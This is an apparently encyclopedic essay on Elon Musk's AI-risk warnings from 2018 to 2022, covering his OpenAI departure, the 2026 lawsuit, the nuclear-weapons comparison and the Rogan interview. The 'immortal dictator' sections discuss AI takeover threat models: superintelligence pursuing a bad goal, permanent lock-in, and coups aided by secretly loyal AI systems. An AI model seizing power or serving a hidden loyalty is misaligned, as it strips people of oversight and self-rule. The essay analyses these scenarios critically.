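# Elon Musk's public warnings about AI, 2018 to 2022

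## Background: Musk's earlier warnings and his departure from OpenAI's board in February 2018

Elon Musk is a South African-born businessman who runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Between 2018 and 2022 he was also among the best-known people warning the public that advanced AI could end humanity or permanently subjugate it. Dangers that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's future are called existential risks. Musk had been warning of this one since 2014, and for part of that time he was funding OpenAI, a laboratory that was trying to build the technology he warned about. His involvement with OpenAI offers the best comparison of his public views with his private conduct, because a lawsuit has since made public much of his correspondence with its other founders.

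Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as driving a car or playing Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* report that when a lawyer asked Musk in 2026 to describe AGI, he said it was AI "as smart as any human". Digital superintelligence is his usual term for AI that far exceeds human intelligence in every field. His gravest warnings concern AGI and superintelligence, so he could call AI a threat to civilization and still sell cars with self-driving software without contradicting himself.

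### The warnings of 2014 to 2017 and the founding of OpenAI

At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared AI's builders to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI threatened the existence of human civilization, and he asked them to regulate it before a disaster happened. He had largely given up hope of that by the autumn of 2018. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, wrote that Musk had called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" during a public quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. ITPro's *Elon Musk steps down from OpenAI board to dodge “potential future conflict”* also reported his claims that AI was more dangerous than North Korea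 and might start a third world war.

These warnings mix several dangers. One is that a machine smarter than its makers escapes their control. Another is that people use AI against each other; Huddleston mentions Musk's worry that somebody might start a war by using it to manipulate information. A third is that a single company develops AGI first and gains power over everyone else. These dangers need different remedies, since careful engineering would not stop a would-be dictator and distributing AI widely would not make an uncontrollable machine easier to control.

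OpenAI grew out of the fear that a single company would win the race to develop AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". In December 2015 the two men, with the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others, announced OpenAI as a nonprofit. Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and had promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

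His private emails from the following months match his public statements fairly well. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he told the founders that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. Sutskever replied that nobody could build such an AI yet because the key ideas were missing. That April, a New York Times reporter asked Musk about Zuckerberg's description of Musk's fears as "hysterical". Musk answered through an aide that AI's power should be widely distributed rather than controlled by one company or person, and that he had helped create OpenAI for this reason.

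In January 2016, within weeks of OpenAI's launch, an unnamed correspondent wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Sutskever partly agreed. He wrote that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open publication helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware, so OpenAI should share less as it came closer to success. Musk replied only "Yup". He therefore accepted early on that "open" described who would benefit from the technology and not necessarily who could inspect it, which made it matter a good deal who ran OpenAI.

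### The dispute over control, 2017

OpenAI released many of the emails from the next two years. In December 2024, during Musk's lawsuit, it published a batch of them in a post called *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). The company chose the emails and wrote the captions, and in at least two places the captions do not quite match the emails.

The dispute began over money. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that the smallest computer cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had grown ten- to a hundredfold. A month later he guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. He meant this as encouragement, but the nonprofit had raised far less. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting on July 13, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any more. On August 11 an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota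 2, a competitive video game, and that night Musk wrote to the others, "This is the triggering event."

Everyone in the negotiations now wanted a for-profit company, but they disagreed over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, wrote that he was also barely willing to compromise on holding between 50 and 60 percent of the equity. According to OpenAI, he said on a call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

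On September 13 Musk set out his design for the board. He would appoint four directors, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three more seats. New investors and independent members would bring the total to 12 or, more probably, 16. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". On a board of 16, his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. But he also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a newcomer, so the dilution he promised depended partly on the consent of his own appointees.

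Brockman and Sutskever did not raise that detail in their email of September 20, 2017, but they saw the general problem. The structure, they wrote, gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, yet in the negotiations he had shown them that it was extremely important to him. He had also told them that their power to walk out was their best protection. They answered that once the company was really on its way to AGI it would matter more than any individual, so a resignation would no longer restrain anyone. Then they turned his own fear on him. He was afraid that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and they were too, so it made no sense to build a company "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". (The following spring Musk would warn the public that AI could become an "immortal dictator".)

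Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. He added that the terms they had been discussing were no longer on offer.

I think this email is the strongest piece of evidence about the dispute, and its strength depends little on OpenAI's captions.

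Brockman and Sutskever wrote the email seven years before OpenAI published it, while they were trying to keep Musk. They were no less critical of Altman, telling him that they could not fully trust his judgment, did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and wondered whether AGI was truly his main motivation. OpenAI's summary of the email omits the criticism of Altman, though the post includes the full text below. The email is evidence of what two colleagues feared Musk might do, but it does not prove what he intended.

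### From "certain failure" to the farewell meeting

The nonprofit still lacked money. In January 2018 its leaders considered selling digital tokens to the public, but Musk refused to support the idea because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. On January 31 Andrej Karpathy, a scientist who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, sent Musk a count of the papers each institution had submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had between 20 and 30 each. Within the hour Musk wrote to the founders that "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

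In the email, Musk named two possible solutions, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and suggested that both might happen at once. OpenAI's caption is more one-sided, saying that he foresaw certain failure unless the laboratory merged into Tesla. Musk also warned that if the founders didn't fix things, his engagement would "drop to near zero" and he would publicly reduce his association with them. If they did, he would become much more involved.

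Brockman's answer that evening brought safety into an exchange that had been about rank. He wanted OpenAI to expand, to try its best to remain a nonprofit, and to put more effort into controlling AI, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years, a forecast that now looks too optimistic.

Musk took the Tesla-only position the next day, based on Karpathy's reasoning. Karpathy argued that computing power was necessary for AGI and perhaps sufficient, that DeepMind was already spending about $250 million a year before computing costs, and that OpenAI could not raise enough to compete. If OpenAI kept publishing its research anyway, it would be helping Google for free. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", with Tesla selling self-driving cars within two or three years and using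 the proceeds to pay for the research. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and called it exactly right. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), an earlier post, quotes Musk's comment that even with Tesla the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small but "just isn't zero". The founders declined because their staff did not want to work at Tesla.

On February 20, 2018, Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting. OpenAI (2018) announced his departure to the public in a post about donors, which said he would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise the organization". The post explained that because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI, his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict". It did not mention the failed negotiations or his belief that OpenAI was bound to lose.

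Musk still believed this on December 26, 2018, when he wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's probability of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The next line was "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email, but it appears in Tech Emails' archive of trial exhibits. Musk ended by saying he hoped he was wrong.

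OpenAI wrote in a March 2024 post that Musk put its probability of success at zero as he left. He may have said so aloud, but the written figure dates from ten months later and applied only if OpenAI did not change dramatically. OpenAI did change. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and it went on to raise billions from Microsoft. By the spring of 2026 its valuation was approaching $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk was right about how much money OpenAI would need to compete, and its own leaders had reached much the same view, but he was badly wrong if he thought that nobody would provide it.

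### Why he left

By 2026 there were several accounts of the departure, and the people giving them had a lot at stake. Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed a charity to enrich themselves, with Microsoft's help. The trial ran from late April to mid-May 2026 in Oakland, California. Musk asked the court to order payment of up to $134 billion, though not to himself, and to remove Altman and Brockman. By then he also owned a competitor, xAI, founded in 2023.

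Musk testified that he had lost trust in his co-founders. According to Bloomberg, he said the majority stake he sought in 2017 was meant to shrink quickly as investors came in, and that the "final straw" came when the others went back on what they had agreed. He concluded that they really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as much as possible. His account fits the angry reply he sent at the time, but fits less well with the email that provoked it. In that email, Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, though they also admitted that thoughts of financial return had been driving their decisions.

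Altman's account centers on control. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told jurors Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Altman recalled, Musk said he had not thought about it much but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from nearly nine years earlier, and he offered the answer as "something like" what Musk had said. Whatever Musk's exact words, the question was fair, because he could have died before giving up control and the board plan of September 13 made no provision for that.

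Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI as an intern in September 2017 and is now its chief futurist, testified about Musk's farewell meeting, which he attended with some 50 or 60 colleagues. According to Local News Matters, he said Musk first gave the staff the official reason for leaving, that Tesla would speed up its AI work and compete for the same engineers. Achiam said Musk then told them he was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to go his own way to move faster. The American Bazaar (2026) adds that Achiam said Musk feared another company would reach AGI first and misuse it. Members of the safety staff asked what would follow if Musk started a race. Achiam testified that he told Musk it was unsafe and reckless to race to build something so poorly understood, and that Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI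 company Anthropic, gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

Musk denied having called anyone a jackass, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. He testified that he does not lose his temper and that, if he used the word, it was in the spirit of "don't be a jackass", according to The Verge's trial report as reposted by AIChief. Lopatto noted that Achiam flatly contradicted him, saying the remark "was not friendly". Achiam has an interest in OpenAI's success, which is a reason for caution about the tone of his account and his praise of the company's leaders. Local News Matters reported that he agreed under cross-examination that his OpenAI equity was worth more than $10 million, while Lopatto reported that he held millions in shares and had already sold more than $10 million worth. The substance of his story is easier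 to believe, because Musk had written in emails three weeks earlier that OpenAI was losing to Google and that Tesla was the way to catch up.

The accounts of Musk's departure are more compatible than the dispute between the people who gave them suggests. The conflict of interest cited in the 2018 post was real. Bloomberg reports that Musk had helped recruit Karpathy to Tesla and had told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem" with pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff. But the conflict resulted from his decision to pursue AI elsewhere, which the post did not explain. His email of January 31 comes closest to explaining it. In it he threatened to withdraw if the others did not change course, and he withdrew three weeks later. The underlying cause was his failed bid for control in 2017, without which he might well have stayed.

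His sincerity is harder to judge. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). In closing arguments quoted in KTVU's *Live updates*, they asked why he had launched xAI as a for-profit company if he believed AGI belonged in a nonprofit. Musk said he had never opposed for-profit AI companies, only the conversion of a charity into one. He also conceded that the profit motive "creates some safety risk" and that xAI suffers from it.

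Musk's fear still seems sincere, because he wrote about DeepMind in much the same terms in private, to people he had no need to impress, as he did in public. But the emails undermine the remedy he offered in public. In 2016 he said that no one company or person should control AI, and in 2017 he asked for initial control of a company that hoped to build it. Someone who sincerely fears a rival's dictatorship can persuade himself that he would be safe to trust with that control. Achiam's objection still applies to him, because a race is dangerous whatever the racers' motives.

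### What the verdict decided

The court did not settle any of this. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control, but the jury did not reach that question.

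On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk had claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The verdict form shows answers only to the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026), so the jury made no finding on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, why Musk left, or whose account of 2017 was true. The verdict therefore does not show that Musk wanted power or that he nearly won.

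Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune (2026), the judge had already suggested that he would struggle there because the deadline for suing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. It is unconfirmed whether he filed the appeal.

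## Spring 2018: AI compared with nuclear weapons, and the "immortal dictator"

A week after his farewell to OpenAI's staff, Musk was again arguing about AI in public, with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had just published *Enlightenment Now*, a defense of science and progress. On a podcast in late February 2018, Pinker said fears of AI were as overblown as the predictions of computer chaos at the start of 2000. Schilling (2018) reports in *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker Over the Future* that Pinker called Musk a hypocrite who warned about AI while being its "most energetic purveyor". Pinker said Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious.

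Musk replied on Twitter on February 27. In the tweet, reproduced in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018), he said Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and general AI, which has "a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". A utility function measures what a system tries to maximize. A car's software has a bounded task, and getting better at that task does not give it other goals.

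This is a good answer about the cars themselves, though the "million times" had no basis, because there was no general AI whose computing power anyone could have measured. But Musk did not mention that less than four weeks earlier, he had privately endorsed Karpathy's plan to fund AGI research with income from Tesla's self-driving cars. Pinker could not have known this. He picked the wrong technology to call dangerous, but Musk's cars were more closely connected to the AGI Musk feared than Pinker realized. Musk could still defend joining the race by arguing that if AGI is coming anyway, careful people should build it, but he did not make that argument in the tweet.

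A later comment by Musk weakens the claim that self-driving and general AI are far apart. In a July 2021 tweet quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he wrote that self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI" and that he had not expected it to be so hard. The point about goals still holds, because a car that needed much of general intelligence to drive would still have a bounded goal.

Pinker also had trouble with the distinction. He called general AI "probably an incoherent concept" in an interview that Quillette published that April, *Steven Pinker* (2018). That claim is much harder to defend now that a single language model can write software, prove theorems and translate.

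### The argument at South by Southwest

On March 11, 2018, Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*, interviewed Musk at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. Musk took questions that audience members had submitted and voted on. Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* described them as mostly soft questions from an adoring crowd. One person did ask why many AI experts were less worried than Musk was.

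Musk first criticized the experts and then turned to the speed of progress. According to MedCity News' *Elon Musk*, the fullest account of his answer, he said AI was improving exponentially and cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. He said it had gone in "maybe six to nine months" from losing to reasonably good players to beating the European champion, then Lee Sedol, then the reigning world champion.

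The dates are only partly right. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* dates the win over the European champion, Fan Hui, to October 2015 and the win over Lee to March 2016. The match against Ke Jie, the world's top player, came in May 2017, nineteen months after the first. "Exponential" is more accurate. The researchers rated the program on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The version that beat Fan scored 3,144, the version that beat Lee 3,739, and the version that won 60 straight online games against top professionals in January 2017 scored 4,858. The rating rose at a fairly steady 110 to 120 points a month. Each equal step on the scale multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a steady rise in rating means the odds grow exponentially.

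Musk also cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It started with random moves, played itself, and used each round of games to train a neural network that guided its search in the next round. According to Gonzalez, in *Elon Musk Stresses Out Over the Telsa Model 3 and A.I*, he said it had beaten AlphaGo 100 games to 0, which is correct. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it won the 100 games. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat the January 2017 program 89 to 11.

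Musk overstated the abilities of AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo, when he said it could read the rules of any game and then beat a human at it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes tests on chess, shogi and Go, with a separate copy trained for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate practice games. The copy that went unbeaten in a 100-game match against Stockfish had trained for more than twice as long.

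All of this evidence concerns narrow AI. In remarks reported in Syrmopoulos's *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*, Musk went on to say that narrow AI would eliminate jobs and improve weapons but was "not a species-level risk", whereas digital superintelligence was. To argue from narrow AI to superintelligence, he needed a reason to expect equally fast progress outside board games. Driving is a counterexample, because it lacks the fixed rules, exact scoring and unlimited free practice of Go. In the same talk, Musk forecast that by the end of 2019 self-driving cars would handle essentially all driving and be at least twice as safe as a person. His 2021 tweet about why this had not happened ended, "Nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality."

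Experts had predicted that a Go program would need another decade to beat the best humans, so their reassurances about the timing of AI deserved less trust after that forecast failed. But the failure was a reason for more uncertainty overall, because progress could be slower than expected as well as faster. Musk instead attributed the experts' doubts to vanity, saying that they defined themselves by their intelligence and disliked the idea of a smarter machine. Even if that were true of some of them, their arguments could still be right.

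### Is AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons?

Musk then made headlines at SXSW by saying that "AI is far more dangerous than nukes." Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, quoted his earlier wording, "potentially more dangerous than nukes", which included a qualifier that he dropped at SXSW. He had already made an unqualified comparison in August 2017, when he tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea, according to Fortune (2017).

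Whether the statement is true depends on a number Musk did not give. One ordinary way to measure a danger is to multiply its probability by the harm it would do. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths,

the same as for an event certain to kill 80 million. At a probability of one in a million, the expected toll drops to 8,000. Nuclear weapons need the same treatment. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people. Its expected toll is 100 million, so AI would be the greater danger only if its chance of killing everyone were above 1.25%, and ten times the danger only at 12.5%. Somebody who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand can accept everything Musk said about superintelligence and still reject the comparison.

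Vague probabilities remain common in this debate. In August 2026 Google DeepMind's chief AI officer put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at "not zero", according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026). That phrase would also cover odds of one in a billion, which amount to about eight expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons could be defended in two ways, even if AI is not very likely to cause extinction. The first is that extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Anyone who gives those lives much weight will regard it as far worse than the deaths of 8 billion people, so a smaller probability is enough to support the claim. The second is to take "dangerous" as referring only to the worst case. Musk is then right if superintelligence could kill everyone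 and nuclear war would leave survivors. But this reading compares a machine that nobody had built with thousands of weapons that were ready to fire, and it does little to show which problem to work on first.

Musk used the comparison mainly to argue for regulation. He said nobody would let people build nuclear warheads whenever they liked, so it was insane to have no oversight of AI, which he considered more dangerous. The analogy holds in some important respects. A private developer of either technology would impose a risk on people who had not agreed to it. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but they cannot if there is no recovering from the first one. Both technologies also depend on scarce inputs that a government could track: enriched uranium or plutonium for warheads, and large numbers of advanced chips for AI.

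The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other respects. A warhead is useful for little besides destruction or threats, while companies and governments want AI for medicine, research and profit, so restricting AI means giving up much more. A trained AI model is also harder to track than fissile material, which inspectors can measure, because the model is a file that a thief can copy. Fear of retaliation discourages a state from attacking a nuclear rival, but a developer who believes that the first superintelligence will decide who wins has a reason to hurry.

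If AI were far more dangerous than a nuclear warhead, the natural conclusion would be that private companies should not build it at all, but Musk did not draw that conclusion. In 2017 he had said that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI and that it had great benefits (quoted in Korosec 2017). At SXSW he said only that if humanity decided to build superintelligence, it should do so very carefully.

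### The oversight body and the laws that followed

Musk proposed a public body with "insight and then oversight", as quoted in *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018). Officials would first learn what developers were doing and only then write rules, which answers the objection that governments know too little to regulate AI. The proposal included no timetable for this learning, although Musk was warning at the same time that progress was exponential. He also did not say at SXSW what powers the body would have or how one country's agency could bind developers in another.

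Musk's other comparisons suit his proposal for an AI regulator better than his comparison with nuclear weapons does. He had tweeted in 2017 that abolishing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would not make flying safer, and in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast he likened the agency he wanted to the regulator of food and drugs. Those agencies deal with products people want, and they can keep unsafe ones off the market.

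By late 2026, some of what Musk had asked for was law. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 2027, New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These state laws mostly provide insight, much of it from the developers' own reports. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models and have them withdrawn. None of these laws makes a company obtain approval before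 releasing a frontier model, as an aircraft maker must before an airliner carries passengers. New York's revenue threshold also falls short of Musk's demand that the body check "everyone".

### *Do You Trust This Computer?*

Musk appeared in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary by Chris Paine, who had earlier made *Who Killed the Electric Car?* It premiered in Los Angeles on April 5, 2018, less than four weeks after SXSW. Cinetic Media and Papercut Films' press release, *Artificial Intelligence Documentary Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), lists interviewees including Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between in the OpenAI negotiations, whom the producers describe as an OpenAI director. According to BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER?* (2018), Musk paid for the film to stream free that weekend because he thought it important "that a lot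 of people see this movie".

He makes three separate claims in the film, all of them quoted by Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*:

- A company or small group that developed "godlike" superintelligence could take over the world.
- An AI that ruled as a dictator would never die, so people could never escape it.
- An AI could destroy humanity without malice, merely because people stood in the way of its goal, as road builders destroy an anthill.

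News reports conflated these claims. *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reported Musk as saying that whoever developed superintelligence could become an immortal dictator. The claim about immortality concerns an AI that rules in its own right, because a human who used AI to seize power would still die. In the anthill claim, nobody would be left for an AI to rule.

Musk's takeover claim was about DeepMind. He says in the film that "a little software update" could let the company's AI take control of Google's whole system, GeekWire reported. He had been writing about DeepMind in similar terms privately since 2016. Viewers did not know that two of his co-founders had raised the same fear about him the previous September.

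Pinker told Quillette that stories of AI takeover assume intelligence brings a will to power, when the two merely evolved together in humans. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, also by Pinker, blames the "parochial alpha-male psychology" of those who imagine such machines. This is an argument against a machine that craves domination, but it doesn't address the anthill comparison, in which the road builders have no wish to dominate ants. Musk had said in 2016, in a Werner Herzog film, that the biggest risk was an AI that followed a badly chosen goal, not one with a will of its own. His example, in Fortune (2016), was an investment program that might start a war because it was told only to maximize a portfolio.

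Pinker has a better reply to that version. He said that a system that pursued one goal and ignored every other would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would build it and give it power. Calling the system stupid does not fit his own definition of intelligence, which he measures relative to goals, because a system can be extremely good at reaching a bad one. His claim that no advanced society would build and empower it is a prediction about how careful engineers and their employers will be. The anthill analogy is weakest here because people, unlike the ants in the path of the road crew, choose what to train an AI to do and can test it before they rely on it. The main disagreement is over whether those tests would catch a bad goal in a system smarter than the testers, which Musk's analogy cannot settle.

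### The "immortal dictator", premise by premise

Musk's argument about permanent rule takes only a few sentences in the film. Written out in full, it needs at least these premises:

1. Someone will build digital superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence could gain more power than everyone else combined.
3. It would use this power to rule and would not give it up.
4. People escape from human dictatorships because dictators die.
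5. An AI would not die.

If all five claims are true, humanity might never escape. Musk defends the fifth, which is easy to accept because operators can copy software onto new machines indefinitely. The fourth needs more scrutiny.

Some dictatorships do end because the dictator dies. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death. But Musk's example in the film is Hitler, who killed himself when foreign armies had nearly finished destroying his regime. The Soviet Union lasted 38 years after Stalin's death, and North Korea's ruling family has stayed in power through the deaths of two leaders. Immortality alone would not make a regime inescapable, because a dictator who never aged could still lose a war or be overthrown by his own generals.

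An immortal dictator would not need a successor. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession is one of the main weaknesses of totalitarian states, because new leaders may believe less in the system and relax it, as happened after Stalin and Mao. The other weakness he stressed was the existence of freer and richer countries, which show a regime's subjects and leaders what they are missing. He therefore worried most about a world government, which would have no such countries outside it. He put the chance of a totalitarian one arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand at 5%, which he admitted was a guess. By his reasoning, an immortal dictator would be much less secure with rival countries than without them, a condition Musk did not mention.

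In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly and to run institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years or longer. This depends on more than immortality, because a living ruler can change his mind and his successors can reinterpret him. Digital systems can store exact copies of a goal in many places, compare the copies and repair any that have changed. This would also make workable the version of Musk's argument that newspapers mistakenly attributed to him, because a human group could die and leave AI systems enforcing its wishes. *AGI and Lock-In* describes what would be possible if some power became dominant and wanted stability, but it does not show that either would happen.

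A regime also needs people to carry out its orders, which may be the most important point Musk left out. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak or stall. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could seize power with very little human support. This would be particularly true if the systems were loyal to him, openly or secretly, or if only his group had access to the best ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans".

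These additions make the argument a serious one. A regime with no rivals, no need for human cooperation and no drift in its goals could plausibly last as long as its machines did, whether an AI or a human group had set it up. But each condition could fail, and the film gives no reason to think they would all hold.

Musk's remedy in the film was to spread the technology. Von Aue's *Elon Musk Warns A.I. Superintelligence Could Become "Immortal Dictators"* quotes him as saying that the "least scary future" he could think of was one with "democratized AI". Spreading AI makes sense as a defense against a takeover by a small group, since it keeps rivals in existence, but it might make the anthill danger worse by increasing the number of developers who could choose a bad goal. It is also hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to nuclear weapons in Austin, because nobody proposes to make the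 world safer by giving more people warheads. He could have reconciled the two by distinguishing shared control of a few closely supervised systems from free access for everyone, but in the spring of 2018 he did not say which he meant.

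## September 2018 to 2019: the Joe Rogan interview and the case for brain implants

Five months after the documentary, on September 7, 2018, Musk was a guest on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast, which streamed the conversation live. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he still named AI as one of his main concerns for the future but said he had become less worried about it, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". He had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it. "This was futile," he said. He had raised the subject with Congress, the state governors and Barack Obama, who he said had listened, but nothing had come of it.

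When Rogan suggested that the world was in a doomsday countdown, Musk said it was not necessarily one. "It could be terrible and it could be great," he said, and the only certainty was that people would not control it. He compared the arrival of self-improving AI to a black hole, because nobody can see what happens past the event horizon. That comparison makes it hard to see how he could be certain that people would lose control. He gave Rogan no argument for that certainty, though much of what he said next depended on it.

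Musk also expected people to use AI against each other before any machine got out of control, and he thought such use was the most likely danger in the early years. This is a more ordinary problem than superintelligence, because governments already have some experience with weapons and the people who hold them.

### The seat-belt argument

Musk used the history of car safety to explain his fatalism. Normally, he said, a new technology causes damage or death, the public protests, investigators spend years on it, and officials write rules only after that. The car industry fought seat belts for more than a decade even though the figures in their favor were "unequivocal". With AI, waiting ten years after the technology became dangerous would be too long.

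The history is about right. Some American carmakers were selling seat belts as an option by the mid-1950s, and federal rules required them in new cars from 1968. But the argument is weaker for people misusing AI, which Musk had just called the most likely danger. Misuse will probably cause smaller disasters first, and legislators can learn from those.

The seat-belt figures were clear because so many people had already died. A regulator who acts before any harm occurs has no such figures and may well write the wrong rule. Musk's answer was the oversight body he had proposed in Austin, which would study AI before regulating it. But he had just listed an insight committee, rulemaking and oversight among the stages that make ordinary regulation so slow. His proposal would have started the same stages earlier, which helps only if somebody knows roughly how much time is left.

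Musk was premature in calling his efforts to persuade governments "futile". California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 without a catastrophe of the kind he feared, although it is much weaker than what he wanted. He also didn't act as if he had given up. In December 2018 he was privately telling OpenAI's founders to find billions of dollars a year, and in 2019 he was still calling for a regulator. His fatalism seems to have been about persuading governments, and it left him free to look for a technical remedy.

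The mood lasted, though. When Musk presented a new xAI model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, and would at least like to be alive to see it (Fortune, 2025).

### Joining the machine

Musk's technical remedy was for people to merge with AI. "If you can't beat it, join it," he told Rogan. He had co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading or sending signals. He wanted what he called symbiosis, a joining of brain and AI so close that the two act together.

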